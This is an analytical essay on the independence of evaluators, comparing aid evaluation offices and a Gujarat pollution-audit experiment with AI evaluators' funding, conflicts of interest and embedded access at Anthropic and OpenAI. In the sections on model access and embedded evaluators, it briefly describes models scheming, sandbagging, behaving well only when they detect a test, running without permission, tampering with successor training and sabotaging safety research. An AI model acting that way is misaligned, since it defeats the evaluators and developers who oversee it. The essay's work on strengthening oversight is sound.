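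One of these offices was a separate agency and the other was a unit inside a ministry, so organisational distance from the people who ran the aid doesn't explain which offices survived. Both governments could close their office by an ordinary administrative decision, and both cited efficiency and organisation as reasons for doing so. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such reasons are sincere. Evaluation offices sometimes produce slow, expensive reports that nobody uses, and a rule against ever closing one would protect the bad offices too.

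A better rule would give the decision to someone the office doesn't evaluate. For example, a government might need a parliamentary committee's consent, and have to give a year's notice, before closing its evaluator or cutting the evaluator's budget by more than 10% in a year. The committee could still consent to closing an office that had failed. Such a rule would have given ICAI time to finish the reviews it had agreed, even if its final budget had been the same.

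### An experiment with pollution auditors

The aid cases show that funders can shrink or close an evaluator, but they don't show that this power changes what evaluators write. An honest office and a timid one may both publish mild reports, and nobody can know what ICAI would have written with a safer budget. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

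Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their air and water pollution and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and plenty of other auditors wanted the work.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and used a lottery to put 233 of them under a different system for two years. They made several changes at these plants:

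- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee that was higher than most plants had been paying and was enough to cover proper measurement.
- They sent technical staff to take some of the readings again soon after the audit. These back-checks showed whether the auditor had reported the truth, and auditors knew that they might happen.
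- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers took their own measurements at some of them too. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the researchers' measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the reported readings were just under the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them.

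Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the heaviest polluters. Plants had more reason to clean up once the regulator received accurate reports and could act on them.

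The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks together. A reformer who copies only the central fund therefore can't count on the same result. Back-checks alone might have produced most of the honesty, even with plants still paying the auditors directly. The old fees may also have been too low to pay for real measurements, in which case auditors made up numbers to save money as well as to please clients. The bonus for accuracy came a year after the other changes, so the researchers could compare reports before and after it, but other things may have changed between the two years.

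Pollution audits also suit this kind of reform well, because instruments measure the pollution, a second team can check the readings, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Evaluators of aid or AI make more judgements that no instrument can settle, so slanted findings are harder to detect and back-checks are less effective. But the incentive to please a paying client is much the same, and the study is strong evidence that this incentive can corrupt an entire market of evaluators.

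### Who pays for AI evaluation

METR has tried to avoid that incentive by refusing developers' money and relying mainly on donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced a grant of about $17 million through a fund that pools money from philanthropists. The new commitments exceed what the World Bank's evaluation office requested for one year, although they are pledges and may cover several years of work.

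METR's donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction. Under an earlier, less strict policy, which its founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

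No developer can cut METR's donations, and METR has several large donors, so it could survive losing one. But donors may prefer some findings to others. Many people who fund the study of catastrophic risks from AI already believe the risks are serious, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise another $71 million. This would push METR's findings in the opposite direction from a developer's money. The two pressures may affect different reports, so they don't cancel out, and readers need to allow for both.

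METR's supply of computing is less dependable than its cash funding because developers decide how many free tokens to give it and can withdraw them. METR describes these tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. It could use donations to replace tokens for models that anyone can buy, though this would leave less money for its other work. It can't buy tokens for models that companies haven't released.

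Developers also raise METR's costs by competing for the same researchers. Its founder wrote that recruitment depends partly on fundraising because of the salaries AI companies offer. A donation-funded evaluator therefore needs a budget that rises with the industry's pay. Fifteen years without real budget growth, which the IMF office went through, would probably ruin it.

### Evaluators who sell to developers

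Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, takes both donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Most of its money comes from donations. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022, roughly 95 percent of the listed donations with stated amounts. Losing Coefficient Giving's support would hurt Epoch more than losing any AI company's business.

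One of the paid projects caused a scandal. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists, with answers that a computer can check. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret so that developers couldn't inflate their models' scores by training on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the collection.

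OpenAI had also received most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch held back a separate set of problems to check for cheating, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced o3, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

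Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch skewed the test in OpenAI's favour. In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent. Differences in the model, the computing power and the set of problems could explain the gap between this score and OpenAI's, but an evaluator eager to please OpenAI might have withheld the result. The harm came from keeping OpenAI's ties to the test secret. For about six weeks, readers treated FrontierMath as independent of the companies it ranked, so they had no reason to be cautious about a client's score. When the ties became public, some readers discounted work that was probably sound.

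Epoch AI now commits to disclosing its research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and before accepting a project it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. But its list of paid projects omits sums and may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a client but can't tell whether it provides 1 percent of Epoch's income or 20 percent, which matters for Epoch's independence as it does for an aid consultant's.

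Disclosure is a weak remedy when the developer pays for the evaluation. The developer negotiates the fee and can decline to hire the evaluator again, as the plants in Gujarat could with their auditors under the old system. Publishing the contract would make this arrangement public, but the evaluator would still have the same reasons to want the next contract.

### Government money and a central fund

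Government institutes don't get their budgets from AI developers. British ministers gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. An AI company can't cancel these budgets, and the departments that provide them don't build the models being tested. In this respect the institutes are better placed than ICAI, whose funder runs the programmes that ICAI reviews.

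Government AI institutes get their budgets from ministers who also want AI companies to invest in their countries, and whose priorities may change quickly. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for helping American companies compete. ICAI's experience suggests that a government institute needs protection from its own department, such as a budget fixed for several years and a requirement that the legislature approve any large cut.

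A government could instead set up a central fund to pay private evaluators, perhaps financed by a levy on developers, and copy the rest of the Gujarat system. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming and the developer has to trust its assigned evaluator with its secrets. A lottery among even three evaluators would still stop a company from picking the most lenient one, though the company might cooperate less with an evaluator it hadn't chosen.

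Back-checks might be easier in one way, because a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model and compare the results, allowing for some randomness in its answers, whereas smoke from a chimney varies from day to day. Repeating the test would catch an evaluator who misreported a score, but not one who chose a weak test. It would also miss a model that behaves well because it detects the test, since both teams would get the same reassuring result. The fund would therefore have to pay some of its checkers to design new tests.

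## Who appoints the evaluators and where they work next

A central fund could stop a developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator, but the people doing the evaluation would still need jobs afterward. In both aid and AI, the organization they evaluated is often the obvious place to look.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a lending department's mistakes were "moderate" or "serious", and the evidence would support either word. She hopes to work in that department in a few years, and its manager will read her report. Nobody has asked her to be lenient, but she writes "moderate" and sincerely thinks it fair. A long report involves dozens of choices like this, such as whether to interview one more critic or mention a failure on the first page. If she makes most of them in the department's favor, the report will be too favorable even if it contains no false sentences.

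Ambition can also make evaluators tougher. Some managers hire their sharpest critics, so an evaluator may write a probing report to show her ability. But she has to guess whether a manager is one of them, and a mild report is usually safer.

Aid agencies try to limit this pressure with rules on who appoints evaluators, how long they serve and where they may work afterwards. The rules are strictest for the head of the office.

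### The head of the office

Only the World Bank's Board of Executive Directors can appoint, reappoint or remove the Bank's Director-General for evaluation. The Director-General can't take a staff job at the Bank afterwards. Managers therefore can't dismiss the Director-General or offer a promotion in return for lenient reports. But when an outside panel reviewed the office in 2015, the Board could still renew the Director-General's five-year term once.

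The panel, whose report the World Bank (2015) published, wanted the Director-General to serve a single five-year term, with no renewal and no job in the Bank Group afterward. It worried mainly about the Board, because a Director-General who hopes for a second term may be tempted to satisfy requests from the executive directors with the most influence over the decision. The ban on later employment doesn't remove this temptation, since it protects the Director-General only from pressure by management. Another review had recommended a single term of five or six years in 2011, but the Bank still hadn't adopted it by 2015.

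The panel's other reasons were that five or six years is long enough to develop and carry out a strategy, that extra years add little, and that a new head brings fresh ideas. These reasons are weaker, since an experienced head may well be better than an untried successor. A single term also has a drawback that the panel didn't discuss at length. A head who can't be reappointed and can't stay at the Bank will spend the last year looking for work elsewhere, perhaps with one of the governments represented on the Board.

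By 2015 the Asian Development Bank, the European Investment Bank and the International Fund for Agricultural Development all limited their evaluation heads to a single term of five or six years. The African and Inter-American development banks, like the World Bank, allowed a head to serve for ten years.

The IMF's Executive Board appoints the director of the Independent Evaluation Office for one six-year term. Under the office's terms of reference, the director can't join the Fund's regular staff afterwards. The director therefore has little to gain from pleasing either management or the Board, although the Board can still dismiss the director before the term ends.

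ICAI's chief commissioner has less protection, because ministers make the appointment. Parliament's International Development Committee questions the ministers' preferred candidate at a public hearing but can't block the choice. The government can also cut ICAI's budget.

Commissioners serve for a few years and then need other work, but it doesn't have to be in the ministry. Alison Evans, who became ICAI's chief commissioner in 2015, left to become the World Bank's Director-General for evaluation in 2019. Moving from one evaluation office to another, as she did, is probably the healthiest kind of move, because someone who hopes to do so has a reason to build a reputation for good evaluations, whatever the ministry thinks of them.

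### Staff who may want to go back

Few of an evaluation office's staff will ever run one, and most of the good jobs are in the organisation they evaluate. Heath (2025), who used to work in the World Bank's evaluation office, has studied the Bank's debate in 1973 and 1974 over whether its evaluation department should report to the Board instead of the president. Most senior managers and executive directors were lukewarm or opposed, as were leading figures in the department itself. The change went ahead in 1974 because the United States, the largest shareholder, pressed for it.

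Opponents worried, among other things, that independence would make it even harder to recruit the best staff. Talented people already had reason to avoid evaluation because the rest of the Bank offered more chances of promotion, and the department would look like a "dead end street" if independence meant that fewer people moved between evaluation and lending. Heath thinks this concern still applies to internal evaluation units generally. His evidence comes from memoranda and minutes, so it shows what people at the Bank feared but doesn't measure how many good candidates stayed away.

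The fear is still plausible. An office that banned all its staff from returning would have to rely on outsiders and people near retirement. They could write what they liked about the lending departments, but they would be worse at noticing what was missing from a project file. If staff could return freely, however, evaluators would be judging their own future managers.

The head and the staff should have different rules. The head approves every report and is usually late in a career, so banning the head from returning to the Bank protects all the office's work while restricting one person who has fairly little to lose. For staff, a temporary restriction would hurt recruitment less than a ban. For example, an evaluator could return to the Bank at any time but could not join a department whose work she had judged for two years. While she works in the evaluation office, its head should also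 control her pay and promotion. Otherwise she depends on the lending managers before she has decided to return.

The IMF office hires more from outside. Its director selects the staff, most of whom must come from outside the Fund, but couldn't freely choose how many should have permanent jobs and how many should be on contracts. *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), an external evaluation of the office, concluded that it had enough resources but needed a better personnel policy. The evaluation proposed giving the director wide freedom to choose the mix within the office's budget. Later that year, the Board allowed three permanent posts, a small step in that direction.

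Neither contract nor permanent employment is clearly safer. Contract staff bring recent experience from elsewhere and may leave before they grow close to the people they evaluate. But they soon have to look for another job, and the Fund is one of the world's main employers of international economists. Permanent staff can upset more people without worrying about their next job, although after fifteen years of working alongside them they may be reluctant to. The choice depends on what the office lacks at the time, which is a good reason to leave it to the director.

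Strict rules are also hard to apply because the field is small. One of the three members of the World Bank's 2015 panel had been an executive director of the Bank, and two of the three experts who reviewed the panel's work had been managers there. Jin left the IMF panel five weeks before it reported, for new duties at another development bank. These ties don't make their conclusions suspect, but a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the subject.

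### Consultants who want the next contract

A ban on later employment at the agency doesn't affect a consultant who wants another contract, perhaps within months, rather than a job there. An office head with a fixed term can report unwelcome findings fairly safely for several years, but the agency can stop hiring a consultant after any report, without dismissing her or giving a reason.

ICAI hires its own consultancies, so the managers under review don't choose who gets the next contract. But a consultancy working for ICAI may also hope to run projects for the ministry or advise it, and that work may be worth much more than a review. A useful conflict-of-interest rule would cover all the business a firm does, or is bidding to do, with the evaluated body.

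AI developers have begun to use consultants too. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it could easily do without the fee, but it also helps corporate clients adopt Anthropic's models, so its commercial interest in Anthropic extends well beyond the evaluation.

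Smaller evaluators have less to fall back on if they lose a client. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. That is reasonable, since otherwise only organisations with generous donors could do the work. But most of Apollo's listed engagements were for OpenAI, so even with fair pay, it would lose much of this work if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

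### The market for AI evaluators

METR's appointments are better protected than ICAI's, because no developer chooses METR's leaders. Staff careers are a problem, though, because developers want to hire the same few people. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but those companies give much of their pay in shares, which a nonprofit can't match.

People therefore move in both directions, and also between evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes these links among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A METR board member who had been its chief operating officer was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

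The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist's item on employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

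According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist didn't include his recent job.

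A former OpenAI employee may know where to look for problems, and readers mainly need to know about his old job and any shares he kept. Someone negotiating with Anthropic, however, has a personal reason to please it during the assessment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist item required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. But the evaluator stayed on the team despite the disclosure. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's template for aid offices is stricter because it bars evaluators from assessing a programme where they are seeking a job.

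So few people can do the work that an expert removed halfway through an assessment would be hard to replace. On the panels that write American heart specialists' treatment guidelines, a member with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. The rule also covers ties to competitors of the company whose product is under discussion. An AI evaluator discussing a job with an AI company could likewise explain how the developer's systems work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

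Shareholdings are easier to deal with, because an evaluator can sell or refuse them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and be independent, meaning they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

A developer can also own part of an evaluator. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still has its stake, one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of a firm that inspects OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake but could still evaluate OpenAI.

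### METR's ties to Anthropic

Friendships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. In a short published statement of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR says its highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially. It promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant reports. In one report, it disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

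In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) replied that METR couldn't do the job, and quoted METR's own disclosure as evidence. An accountant would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their bosses had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw.

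Gyges also notes a connection through Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Several prominent METR employees used to work there, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The essay's other objections are that METR has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

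The comparison with accountants is the best part of this criticism. METR's policy allows it to disclose a tie and continue working, whereas an auditor with the same tie would have to give the work to someone else. But the disclosure doesn't show how many METR employees have close friends at Anthropic, or whether those employees worked on its assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether METR would have to withdraw or just reassign a few people. The ties also don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its willingness to publish them counts in its favour. Gyges credits METR with candour and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR should do this, and the firm could report how many assessors had ties, and of what kind, without naming anyone.

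The question has become more pressing since the essay appeared. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's website lists only 27 technical staff, so few people could replace them. Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's researchers will learn more about the company, but will also make friends there and hear about jobs.

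In bank supervision, the precedent that Amodei chose, American law bars a senior examiner who has been responsible for a particular bank from taking paid work there for a year after leaving the regulator. METR would probably struggle to impose the same rule by contract, because California, where it is based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from taking a lawful job. Legislators could create an exception for embedded evaluators. In the meantime, METR could move its embedded staff between developers every year or two, although each newcomer would need months to learn how a company works.

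## What the evaluator is allowed to see

An embedded evaluator may spend months learning how a company works, but she can learn only from what the company lets her see. Access has several parts, and an evaluator can have plenty of one and none of another. The phrases people tend to use, such as "full access" or "employee-like access", don't show these differences.

In the wells example, the reviewer needs documents, including any memo in which an engineer warned about weak pumps. She needs to talk to people, such as that engineer, without the project manager in the room. She needs to inspect or operate systems herself, such as the payments database or, for an AI evaluator, the model. She needs enough time to do all this. She also needs to choose what to ask for, because a manager who selects the files can leave out the memo without refusing a request.

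### Access by right and by permission

An evaluator has access by right when a rule obliges the evaluated body to provide it and someone above management can enforce the rule. Access by permission lasts only as long as the evaluated body agrees. The difference shows when the evaluator asks for something embarrassing or comes back after a critical report. One weakness Bak-Coleman identifies in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is that it can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing the current evaluation.

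The IMF's evaluators have a right to broad access. In 2017 Charles Collyns, the new director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), told a meeting with campaign groups that the office could see "virtually all information" and that the Fund's staff had to speak to it. The office's rules exempt material covered by lawyer-client privilege. *The IEO's Second Decade*, by Collyns and Lamdany, reports that evaluators interview Board members, managers, staff and officials from member countries, read internal documents, and use the Fund's own data on budgets and personnel.

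The World Bank's office has a similar right of access to the Bank's staff and records. Neither office can force a borrowing government to open its files, so a study of why a ministry never repaired its pumps depends partly on the ministry's goodwill.

The ban on interfering with current operations also limits when the IMF office can examine something. Collyns and Lamdany write that this has at times strained its relations with staff, and occasionally with the Board. Aid evaluators can often wait, because the lessons of an old loan still apply to the next one, but an AI evaluator who waits until a developer has finished with a model may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

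### The euro-area evaluation

The IMF office's right of access was tested hardest in its 2016 evaluation of the Fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. The Fund had made these loans quickly, alongside European institutions, during a crisis that threatened the euro. Its rules allowed unusually large loans only if the borrower would very probably be able to carry its debt. Staff couldn't say that about Greece in 2010, so the Fund added an exception for crises that might spread to other countries, and did so in the same set of papers that proposed the loan. Anyone judging such decisions would want to know who made them and what those people knew at the time.

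The office reported that staff had prepared many documents outside the Fund's regular channels, and that it couldn't locate written records on some sensitive matters. It couldn't always establish who had made a decision or what information had been available, and it couldn't assess how far management or staff had been responsible. The office disclosed these gaps in its published report, so readers could see where the evidence was thin.

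Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, agreed that technical analysis should be free of political interference, but said the office hadn't shown in its report that there had been any. The office didn't drop the issue of access. Collyns told the 2017 meeting that the affair had led to a reaffirmation of the office's right to information, and that a new information-sharing protocol was on the way.

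A protocol can settle who handles a request, how fast, and who decides if the two sides disagree, but it doesn't help if the records don't exist. When records are missing, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they were withheld, lost or never made, and a right of access solves only the first of these problems. It needs to come with a duty to record important decisions and keep the records. An AI developer would need to keep the logs of what its AI agents did, the versions of a model saved during training, and the discussions that led to a release, many of which probably take place in chat messages.

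Despite the incomplete records, Collyns and Lamdany list the evaluation among those that contributed to policy changes, including guidance the Board approved in 2018 on lending to members of currency unions.

### What each level of access to a model can show

AI evaluators work with very different amounts of access, and each level supports some claims and leaves others open.

| Level of access | What it can support | What it can't support |
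|---|---|---|
| Public interface: the released model, as customers get it | How the product behaves on the tasks the evaluator tried | What the model could do without its safeguards, or what unreleased models can do |
| Early versions, some with fewer safeguards | What the model is able to do, in time to affect its release | Whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test |
| Raw reasoning text: what the model writes while working out an answer | Whether the model wrote about deceiving someone or being tested | Whether the text contains all of the model's reasons |
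| Internal documents and interviews | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether the developer left something out |
| Embedded work: company tools, logs and staff, over weeks or months | How training changed the model, and whether monitoring works in practice | Anything in an excluded category, or anything that left no record |

A released model may refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus. An evaluator who has only that version can't tell whether the model could explain it without its safeguards, but she can test this directly if she also has a version without them. Her results also depend on the "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator without a good harness may therefore underestimate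 what the developer's own engineers can do with the model.

A model's raw reasoning text can help evaluators detect scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside organisations this text for that purpose. Some cases might be visible only there. But a model may act for reasons that it never writes down, so incriminating text is much stronger evidence than innocent text.

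Documents and interviews let the evaluator check the developer's argument as well as its model. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used existing internal material, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received 110 pages of extra material for one review and answers to more than 70 questions over two months.

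Access to private material can change an evaluator's conclusions. In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The private version included real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded from these that two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. A reader of the public version alone would have had trouble reaching that judgement.

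Documents can also replace a test that an outsider can't run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results, and changed the final procedure in response. Their review was a useful check on the method, but they still had to trust that OpenAI had carried out the experiment as described.

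The case for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face hacking incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and in that time the model might start running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on company procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses the model.

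This argument is sound, even though it would benefit Apollo, which hopes to do such work. An evaluator who wants to know whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alarms has to look at the alarms and ask the people who receive them.

### From short tests to desks inside the company

In April 2025 METR reported on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had access to the model, but said it had done the tests in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. It expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. A hurried test therefore gives a minimum for what a model can do, while a safety decision needs an estimate closer to the maximum.

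By November 2025, OpenAI said that by default it gave evaluators models that were ready, or nearly ready, for public release, with deeper access where an evaluation needed it. For GPT-5, it had provided early versions and some with fewer safeguards. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning text, and instructions for setting up its own coding harness. It also updated its answers to METR's questions about its safety claims. METR had far better access than it had for o3, but it was still examining one model from outside the company.

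After Anthropic promised employee-like access in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. More than 100 people soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to embed evaluators from several organisations. The signatories wanted evaluators to examine training, safeguards and serious incidents as well as models, and to tell the public what access they had.

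Under the October arrangement with Anthropic, METR's six embedded staff can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with competitors, so a leak would be damaging, and because the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. Employees can share it if it does matter and the company approves.

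Architecture may matter more often than this suggests. If a developer redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in readable text, a monitoring system that reads the text would miss more. An evaluator who didn't know about the change might keep trusting that system. Anthropic's exception could cover this case, but METR would have to know enough to ask.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. 春夏冬 describes three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs to answer a narrow question. The middle tier offers more information and more freedom to publish. Only METR's arrangement is in the top tier, though Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators there.

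In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may examine | Main limits |
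|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools, systems and information, including how training proceeds | Customer data, privileged material and usually architecture are off limits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | In the first stage, selected models and training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems | Six people for four months; OpenAI scopes the access |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a long stretch of training by trial and reward | That one run, in the first phase |
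| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and many past transcripts | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious investigations, but they give evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but thinks the company appears to be retreating from a stronger commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

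Narrow access can be enough to support a narrow claim. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, so it could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's monitors missed a certain kind of misbehaviour in that run, but not that OpenAI's monitoring works across the company. However good the evaluators are, they would miss problems with a system that nobody selected for assessment.

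Transluce has found an easy way to make access by permission work more like a right. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but readers will know that it did. Transluce can also take access disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is the closest these arrangements come to letting an evaluator appeal past management to the board, as aid evaluators can. Every outside AI evaluator should ask for both terms.

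More access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. For its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw extensive private data. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Access let METR disagree on specific grounds, which is more useful than an outsider's general suspicion.

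### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators place inside the largest banks. The two jobs have a similar purpose. A bank knows more about its risks than outsiders do, and the public may suffer if things go wrong, so someone without a stake in the bank's profits should see what its managers see. Examiners also visit competing banks and have to keep each one's secrets, as METR does with developers.

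However, the examiners' access is a legal right. American banking law lets federal examiners investigate all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them after a bad report. Anthropic chose METR and, as Gyges objects, can end the arrangement. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, although the stated purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

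The law also makes it safer for banks to share documents with their supervisors. A statute lets a bank show its supervisor a lawyer's confidential advice without losing the legal privilege that keeps the advice from everyone else. A developer that gave METR the same kind of document would risk losing that privilege, and might then have to produce the document in a lawsuit. This makes one of Anthropic's exclusions, the one for privileged material, hard for the company to drop by itself. Legislators could extend the banks' protection to developers that share documents with approved AI evaluators.

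METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can publish much of what it concludes. Bank examiners' reports, by contrast, are confidential, and the public has to rely on the regulator to act on them. A law that copied bank supervision would give evaluators secure access but stop them from publishing their conclusions, which is now their main source of influence.

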